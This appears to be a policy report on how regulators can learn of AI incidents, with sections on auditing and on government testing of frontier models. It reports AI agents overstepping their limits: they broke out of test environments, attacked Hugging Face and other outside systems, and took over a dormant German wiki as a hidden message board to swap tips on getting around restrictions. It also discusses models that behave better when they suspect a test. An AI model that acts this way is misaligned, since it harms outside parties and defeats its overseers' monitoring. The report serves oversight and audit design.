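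The argument for a duty to report seems stronger in this case than in many others because one of the two models was a version of a commercial product. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, a company could say that no model on the market was involved. Limiting the duty to models on the market would be odd, though, since the unreleased model did most of the damage.

The AI Office has acted without waiting for lawyers to agree. It found first OpenAI's and then Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies.

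### What outside researchers found

In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of unauthorized AI agents. They found DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers, where agents had made more than 15,000 edits, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. The agents had used the site as another message board. Willison dates the first posts there to May 24, and test edits on a related wiki to May 11.

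The site's owner could have complained, but anyone was very unlikely to notice an intruder on a dormant wiki. The researchers could find the activity only because the agents had written on public pages. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* explains that the researchers had no other evidence. They could read the messages but not the agents' private reasoning, so Von Arx could say only that it was "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI had wanted this.

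OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, the day after the researchers' report came out, but it had apparently known for some time. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, says the company stayed quiet for weeks, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters for the claim that its leadership knew. TNW also says outside researchers found the activity and none of the monitoring in place caught it. These claims are consistent if OpenAI came across the wiki while investigating the Hugging Face attack, but that is a guess. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

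It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said on September 7 that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. TNW took this to mean a report on the wiki, and noted that Regnier wouldn't say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, and some journalists may have misunderstood him. If reporters who follow the subject closely can't establish whether a report exists, the public is unlikely to be able to check whether companies comply.

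The duty to report is also uncertain. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which TNW says sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents' use of a dormant website as a notice board may not fall into either category, since they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. But a regulator worried about subtle misbehavior would surely want to know that thousands of agents had found a place outside the company to exchange tips on getting around restrictions.

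By September 9 the Nightingale group had identified 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorized actions, according to Fortune (2026). Other independent researchers then reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, and had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the other claims. Euractiv quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the case but had received no formal incident report.

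The RubyGems dispute is typical of what outsiders can and can't establish. They can often prove that an agent visited a public system, because the visit leaves traces there. Whether the agent was attempting an attack depends partly on its reasoning, and OpenAI has the records of that reasoning.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

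Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and for publishing what it found. But the order of events suggests that it would not have looked, at least not then, if OpenAI's agents had chosen a victim less likely to notice them. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Only weeks earlier, in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, KQED had warned that silence from the other companies, including Meta, didn't mean that nothing had happened there.

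On August 10 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a group of members of Congress in sending Anthropic a list of questions. Anthropic replied on August 24. Casar (2026) wrote back on September 2 that the company had withheld its logs and had failed to answer most of the questions fully. By his account, the unanswered ones included:

- how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container, and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public
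- which internal systems a compromised model could reach
- what period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones
- whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, and whether anyone there or at Irregular, which was also involved in the tests, had noticed odd activity before July 23
- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it came
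- when Anthropic's rules require staff to tell company leaders, affected parties or the government about an incident

The first question matters most to a regulator, because the three breaches are only the cases in which a model reached somebody else's systems. The third determines how useful the review is. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate would be useful if the review covered every hacking test Anthropic had run that year, but would mean very little if it covered mostly tests in which a model had no route to the internet. Definitions matter at least as much. The UK's AI Security Institute, which counted unsanctioned actions, recorded 19 in ten runs.

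Casar's letter also quotes a worrying detail from Anthropic's reply. The company's Mythos 5 model recognized that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if the model's environment was real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the environment was simulated. An agency could hardly have learned this from the victim, which would have seen only the package. Anthropic volunteered it, so the reply was more candid than Casar's summary suggests.

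Both companies have said that the safeguards on their public products would have stopped this behavior. They may well be right, since the tests ran without many of those safeguards. But as Casar points out, nobody outside Anthropic can check its claim while the company keeps the logs.

Casar set a deadline of September 15 for full answers and asked Anthropic to commit to a report as thorough as OpenAI's. A letter from a member of Congress can put specific questions on the public record, so that anyone can see which ones a company didn't answer, but it can't compel the company to answer them or commit to a report. Mission Local reports that members who asked OpenAI for key records had little success. An agency that can demand answers, like the AI Office, could start from Casar's list of questions.

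### The police tip, the visa applications and Epoch AI's website

In two other cases from Anthropic's tests, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 visa applications, a public authority received the evidence directly. People also send police false tips and visa offices unfinished forms, so neither authority has much reason to suspect an AI model. An official might notice such an event but would have almost no chance of connecting it to a developer.

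Neither case seems to meet California's threshold, because nobody was hurt and neither appears to involve a model deceiving Anthropic. The errors were small, but in both cases a model took real actions when it was supposed to be practicing, which is also how the three breaches happened.

Sometimes an outside group runs the test instead of the developer. Trajectory Labs, for example, ran tests that sent agents onto the website of Epoch AI, a research group. The three state laws require frontier developers to report incidents, so an outside tester would not have to tell a state even about an incident that met the definition. The developer would have to report it only if it learned of the incident.

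### Evidence from another company

Companies can also find problems in each other's models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models after researchers at Amazon reported findings about them. The order came on June 12, and the models returned on July 1, as Lawfare described in October.

Unlike most complainants, a company like Amazon has staff who can test a frontier model properly and describe the results in terms an official can check. Amazon has reason to overstate a flaw in Anthropic's models, since it sells competing ones, but also to keep quiet about it, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models.

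The order alone doesn't show how strong the evidence was. The models could have come back after 19 days because Anthropic had dealt with a serious danger that the findings revealed, or because the government came to understand that the findings had never justified a withdrawal. The first explanation is the most favorable to the government and the second is the most favorable to Anthropic, and the dates fit both. An agency that can repeat a rival's test before acting doesn't have to rely on either company's word.

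Evidence from rivals is also limited to the models they can access, normally those already on sale. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was available to a small number of OpenAI staff.

### What news databases can find

A regulator without access to a company's records could try to track incidents through public databases. The AI Incident Database gathers news articles and other public reports that people submit and editors review. The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to find news stories, group them into events and write summaries.

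The monitor did register the biggest cases, but its entries can be badly wrong. It has at least three entries for the German wiki takeover. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, two years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. The third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face.

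That attack has at least two more entries of its own. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated July 21, the day of OpenAI's announcement. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) wrongly identifies the system involved as ChatGPT. The attack involved an unreleased research model and a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

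So two events produced five entries. Counting entries to see whether AI incidents were increasing would partly measure how many newspapers had covered each story, and sorting them by date would place the wiki takeover before the agents existed. The monitor labels its summaries as AI-generated and warns that they don't represent the OECD's official views. Human editors, like those at the AI Incident Database, should catch more of these mistakes, though they work from the same kind of source.

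The larger problem, which better editing wouldn't fix, is that a database built from news can't include an event before a journalist reports it. The first entry about Hugging Face came ten days after the agents began to take over its systems, and the first entries about the wiki came 103 days after the first posts there. Such databases are most useful to an agency as an index of what is already public, for example to check whether a company has reported everything that newspapers have written about it.

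Collections of transcripts that users post online can reveal problems that no newspaper would report. For example, users whose chatbots lie about having finished a task may post the conversations, and a researcher who gathers thousands of these posts may see a pattern. But users tend to post what is strange or funny, and they can crop or invent a conversation, so only the developer's logs could confirm that a transcript is authentic. Users also can't post conversations with models they have never used, so ChatGPT users' posts would have contained nothing about the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

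The wiki was an exception because the agents posted the transcript themselves, on a public website. This allowed researchers to collect the data, which Willison turned into a searchable 68-megabyte database. The database is the richest public record of misbehavior in any of these cases.

### Which incidents nobody finds

Nearly all the incidents described here came to light because an agent touched something that belonged to an outsider or left logs that someone later had a reason to search. A regulator who treats these incidents as typical will misjudge what agents usually do.

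An invented example shows how far off the public's impression could be. Suppose that developers' agents exceed their limits 200 times in a year, reaching an outside system in 40 cases and staying inside the company in the other 160. If half of the outside cases and 5% of the inside ones become public, the public hears of 20 outside cases and 8 inside ones. Outside cases then make up 71% of the events the public hears about, but only 20% of all events.

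The real proportions are unknown, but at most about a third of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California had been public. The losses it admitted were only the ones it had found.

The dates can mislead in a similar way. The German wiki and RubyGems incidents and the first of Anthropic's breaches all date from April or May 2026, so frontier models did not suddenly become dangerous that summer, as the timing of the discoveries might suggest. People started looking harder in July. More capable agents may well have made such events more common, but we can't separate that from the effect of the search using only a list of discoveries.

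The takeover that OpenAI's staff found on July 5 shows how easily a serious incident can stay hidden. Agents had gained administrator-level control of a service inside the company. OpenAI repaired the damage, told the software's maker about the security flaw and resumed testing two days later. The details are public because a worse incident followed. If the agents had stopped there, the software's maker might have been the only outsider with any hint of the takeover.

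## Audits required by law

No outsider had a right to ask OpenAI what happened in the July 5 takeover. A third-party audit gives an outside body the right to ask such questions, at least about some of a company's records or systems.

### What an auditor checks

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence. Government and private firms can share these steps differently. In American aviation, a public authority takes a large part in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors.

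The auditor needs a standard to judge against, which may be a number, a list of legal duties or the company's own promises. If the standard is weak, even an honest auditor will pass a company that meets it.

An audit can examine a company's procedures, what its software does, or both. An audit of procedures checks whether the company has a rule for something, such as investigating alerts, and whether staff follow it. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI's staff responded to alerts might well have recorded the June 27 alert as a success, since responders traced it to its source. Reading the agents' messages would have given the auditor a chance of seeing the problem. Brookings describes a similar range, from a review of documents to a full inspection of a system and its use, and notes that intensive audits are far more likely to find flaws.

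Under most audit laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that owns no shares in the company may still want its contract renewed the next year.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

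The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

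Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, searching as a job seeker would and spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

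The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is breaking the law.

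The published audits may also be the favorable ones. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine (2%) were below 0.8. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That can be rational, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost much more. Companies make the same calculation when they decide whether to report an incident.

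### What the hiring audits missed

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In this larger set, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%, so this figure contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to.

They also found serious problems with the data. Some auditors used invented test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. One generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the tool treats people. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so an employer could post an audit that used data from few or none of its own applicants.

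In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 20 people of unknown sex had applied in the earlier example. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that the applicants of unknown sex or race resembled the others.

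Even complete data can hide discrimination if the auditor combines different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance ignores the difference between overall ratios and ratios for each position. In this invented example, women do worse in both jobs:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
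| Accounting | 40 of 200 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 160 of 400 (40%) | 149 of 400 (37%) | 0.93 |

The combined ratio looks healthy because more women applied for the job that was easier to get.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a similar result in a real audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone hired had registered, the impact ratio was about 0.93, and an audit limited to the New York method would have found no discrimination. The researchers examined each stage of hiring and found five disparities that the overall figure concealed. For example, the ratio for full-time jobs was 0.76 at the shortlisting stage.

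### Two complaints in two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. DCWP said in testimony that it had not received many. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026) puts the total at two in two years.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the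 law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had access to the audits, which were public, but it had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

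DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

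The department has since gained a new commissioner from the FTC, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These should help it read audits properly, but they won't help with employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them unless the department uses its subpoena power to check.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

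The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform first assesses the risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights. An outside auditor then checks whether it has met its duties under the Act. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that a separate EU regulation sets out the methods, tests and evidence in more detail.

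The platform pays for the audit, but the Act limits its ties to the auditor. The auditor can't have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor finds deficiencies, the platform must correct them or justify a different course, and an implementation report must describe what it has done. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) explains that the platform then undergoes another evaluation.

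The platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Facebook and KPMG auditing TikTok. The auditors passed the platforms on most of their duties but found that they fell short on others.

It is harder to show that the audits have changed what regulators do. The European Commission receives the reports and can use them to decide what to investigate. But its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from a case it had largely built before any audit was due. The Commission had told X in July 2024 that its blue checkmarks misled users and that it was too secretive about advertising and too restrictive with researchers. An audit may have helped the Commission confirm these points, but the Commission can't have first learned of them from an audit.

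### The Gujarat experiment

Neither New York nor the EU has tested whether auditors would report differently if companies didn't choose them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this for industrial pollution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The Indian state of Gujarat required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system, while the others continued as before.

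The new system lasted two years and changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so plants could no longer reward or punish them.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random 20% of the measuring points and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

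Under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many reported readings fell just under the limit, as if the auditors had picked a number that would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them, so the difference wasn't simply that the new system attracted better people.

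The plants responded by polluting less. Averaged across pollutants, their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much plants normally differ from one another). The worst polluters made most of the reductions, perhaps because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

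Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had rechecked the readings. The result also depended on a regulator willing to act on bad news.

### What carries over to AI

A hiring-software auditor or an AI evaluator that depends on its client for future work seems to have much the same incentive as the Gujarat auditors. An agency could remove that dependence by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Stein and colleagues recommend funding outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees.

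An agency can also recheck a small random sample of an auditor's findings, which will probably include a false one if the auditor has falsified many. If the agency rechecks 20% of the findings, an auditor who falsifies one has a 20% chance of having it rechecked, and an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For AI, a second team could repeat some of the tests or read a random selection of the same logs.

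The measurements carry over less well to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. No instrument measures how likely a model is to deceive its developer. If two audit teams disagreed about that, the agency might not know whether one was dishonest or both had made reasonable judgments. Facts, such as how many alerts went unanswered, would be easier to recheck.

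An agency that oversees hundreds of plants can compare auditors and notice one who always reports readings just under the limit. An AI regulator would oversee only a few frontier developers, so it would have to judge each audit largely on its own merits.

### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315, which also created the state's incident-reporting rules, requires the audits for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

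Each year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's requirements for a *frontier AI framework*, a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must also send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

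Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their safety practices to asking them to show that those practices work. An auditor who can see internal records could catch a company that promises to monitor its agents and doesn't. That would improve on the other state laws, under which the company describes its own compliance.

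But the developer writes the plan. Suppose one company promises to investigate every monitoring alert within 24 hours and misses the deadline for 5% of them, while another promises to investigate alerts "as appropriate". The first company may get the worse audit even though it could well be safer. After a few such audits, its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. The state could limit this by issuing guidance on how specific a plan must be.

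The table compares who controls the audit, and what the auditor checks, under each system.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Standard | Main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employer | Employer | Ratios to publish, no minimum | Outcomes of a hiring tool |
| Digital Services Act | Platform, within limits | Platform | Duties in the Act | Procedures and some systems |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Legal pollution limits | Emissions |
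| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Law's requirements and developer's own plan | Mostly procedures |

### How much an auditor can see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With *white-box access*, an auditor can examine a model's weights and internal activity, search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to check for hidden abilities. With what they called *outside-the-box access*, an auditor can see how the developer built and tested the model, including its code, training data, documents and internal test results.

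Black-box tests can easily miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, an auditor who does 1,000 test runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The developer's logs of a million runs would contain about 100 examples. Someone would still have to find them, but software can search logs for signs such as deleted records or unexpected internet connections. The auditor's tests also have to resemble the conditions in which the problem occurs. OpenAI's agents built their message board while many were sharing a software service. An auditor testing one model through a chat window would not have reproduced those conditions.

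Each type of access answers different questions. This is how they might have applied to the attack on Hugging Face:

| Access | What an auditor could have learned |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | That the models were capable of hacking |
| Weights and internal activity | Possibly, whether a model was concealing its aims |
| Logs | That agents were exchanging notes and faking records |
| Internal documents | Who received the alerts, and what the rules told them to do |
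| Staff interviews | Why responders thought the tests could continue |

Interviews are useful because documents rarely record what people considered and rejected. They also give employees a way to raise a concern without finding the right government office. But an employee may say little if a manager is in the room or if the company can identify them from the audit report, so auditors should be able to speak to staff privately.

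Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed a scale for comparing audits. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs an institute that promotes such audits. The scale has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which express how confident an outsider can be in the auditor's conclusions. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and resembles the best outside assessments that companies already commission. Audits at higher levels involve more access, take longer and examine more of the company. At level 4, auditors would verify the company's claims continuously and could detect deliberate deception by it. That level of assurance might be enough to support an international treaty.

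Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't think auditors can deliver the top levels yet. The scale would help regulators, who currently learn very little from the word "audited". Two companies could both publish clean reports, one after a two-week review of documents and the other after six months with access to logs and staff. Putting the level on the cover would show the difference, provided somebody checked that the audit met it.

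### Security, cost, standards and staff

Giving outsiders access to a model's weights creates more ways for a thief to get them, and developers can object to audits for that reason. But an auditor doesn't need to take a copy away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their methods through a controlled interface, or work on the company's premises under strict rules. Logs need similar protection. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies carry out the most sensitive tests of a model's internals, while audits of governance and security, along with black-box tests, are left mostly to private firms under public oversight.

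The direct cost looks manageable for large developers. If an audit took 12 people half a year, at $500,000 per person per year (invented figures), it would cost $3 million. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at Illinois's threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Delay could cost more if a company had to wait for an audit before releasing a model. Illinois avoids this delay by requiring audits once a year instead of before each release, but a developer may have replaced a model by the time an auditor reports on it. Brundage and colleagues favor continuous audits partly for this reason.

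The lack of agreed standards is a stronger objection, because an auditor can't say whether a model is safe enough if nobody has defined "enough". But an auditor can still answer many useful questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, whether its count of incidents matches its logs and whether it fixed the problems it found. New York's experience suggests that waiting for a precise standard wouldn't fully solve the problem, since employers there could satisfy the law with random numbers even though the impact ratio is precise.

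The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Even for hiring tools, Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors, three of whom produced 56% of the reports. Frontier audits require much rarer skills, and the companies under audit can pay more for them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. Singer and colleagues think California must strengthen its system for evaluating frontier models, which will also require more capacity. Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

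With so few qualified firms, an agency could hardly assign auditors at random, because most of them may already have worked for the company being audited. The agency, rather than the company, could still choose an auditor from the firms without a recent contract, and hire another firm to recheck a sample of the work. Each audit would then need two teams, and the qualified firms may struggle to supply even one.

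## Direct testing and inspection of frontier models

If private auditors are scarce, a government can employ its own testers. They give a model tasks and watch what it does, so they can find misbehavior that has no victim, or whose victims are unaware of it. An agency can also inspect a developer by reading records of its models' past work and talking to its staff. Tests show how a model behaves in situations the agency thought of, but inspectors may also find things nobody anticipated, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face.

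### What three governments may test or demand

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, but it has no legal right to access them. Companies provide access by agreement and could stop doing so.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, also relies on agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

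An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because of that month's export-control order against Anthropic and because OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

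The order therefore seems to have changed companies' incentives more than their legal duties. A developer can still refuse to hand over a model, but it now has reason to worry about how the government will respond. That worry may lead developers to give testers access, but an export control itself only stops a company from distributing a model, and the government learns nothing from it about how the model behaves. Outsiders can't judge how well the framework works. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

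Only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate with testing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model if it can't tell from the company's documents whether the company is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the office's scientific panel of independent experts. The office can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

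| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement; the 2026 order seeks up to 30 days before release | Can demand it |
| If a company refuses | No penalty | No direct penalty, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None of its own | Yes |

Compulsory powers don't guarantee better evidence. AISI has years of experience with models that companies chose to share, whereas the AI Office's powers are only a few months old. But when sharing is voluntary, a company can withhold the model that regulators most need to examine.

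### How many runs it takes

Suppose a model does something forbidden once in every 10,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. If *p* is the chance of the behavior in a single run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing it, testers need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. After 1,000 runs without misbehavior, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 333. A model that did a million tasks a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

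If a model behaves well whenever it identifies a run as a likely test, and it does so in 90% of test runs, only one test run in ten can reveal misbehavior, so testers need about 300,000 runs. Both assumptions are invented, as are the other identification rates in the table.

| Share of test runs in which the model suspects a test | Chance of misbehavior per test run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
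|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

If each run took two hours and an agency could do 200 at once, 30,000 runs would take 12.5 days and 300,000 would take 125 days. The larger number would not fit into the 30 days in the American order unless the agency had far more computing power.

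Testers also have to spot the misbehavior. In 300,000 runs, they would expect only about three real cases. If software wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs, staff would have to find those three among about 3,000 false alarms. Reading the flagged runs at 20 minutes each would take about 1,000 hours, which a small team could manage. Software that missed half of the real cases would be a worse problem, because the agency would then need 600,000 runs.

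Testers can find misbehavior in far fewer runs than random sampling requires by building situations that make it more likely. If a scenario raises the rate to 1 in 100, they need only about 300 runs. But the result doesn't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, and a contrived scenario may be easier for the model to recognize as a test.

### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be under test, which can make it behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs software agents that search for misbehavior.

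AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends. If the model behaved well in all of those cases and misbehaved in one of every 10,000 others, testers would need about 750,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave.

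But the 96% doesn't show that the model behaved any differently. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and a model that reasons carefully might mention the possibility routinely. Even a model that is sure it is being tested may act as it would have anyway. To find out whether suspicion affects behavior, researchers have to vary how strongly a model suspects a test and see whether its behavior changes.

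Testers can make a scenario more realistic, or they can intervene inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognizing tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is direct evidence that suppressing such activity can change a model's behavior, but it applies to one older model and a particular set of tests.

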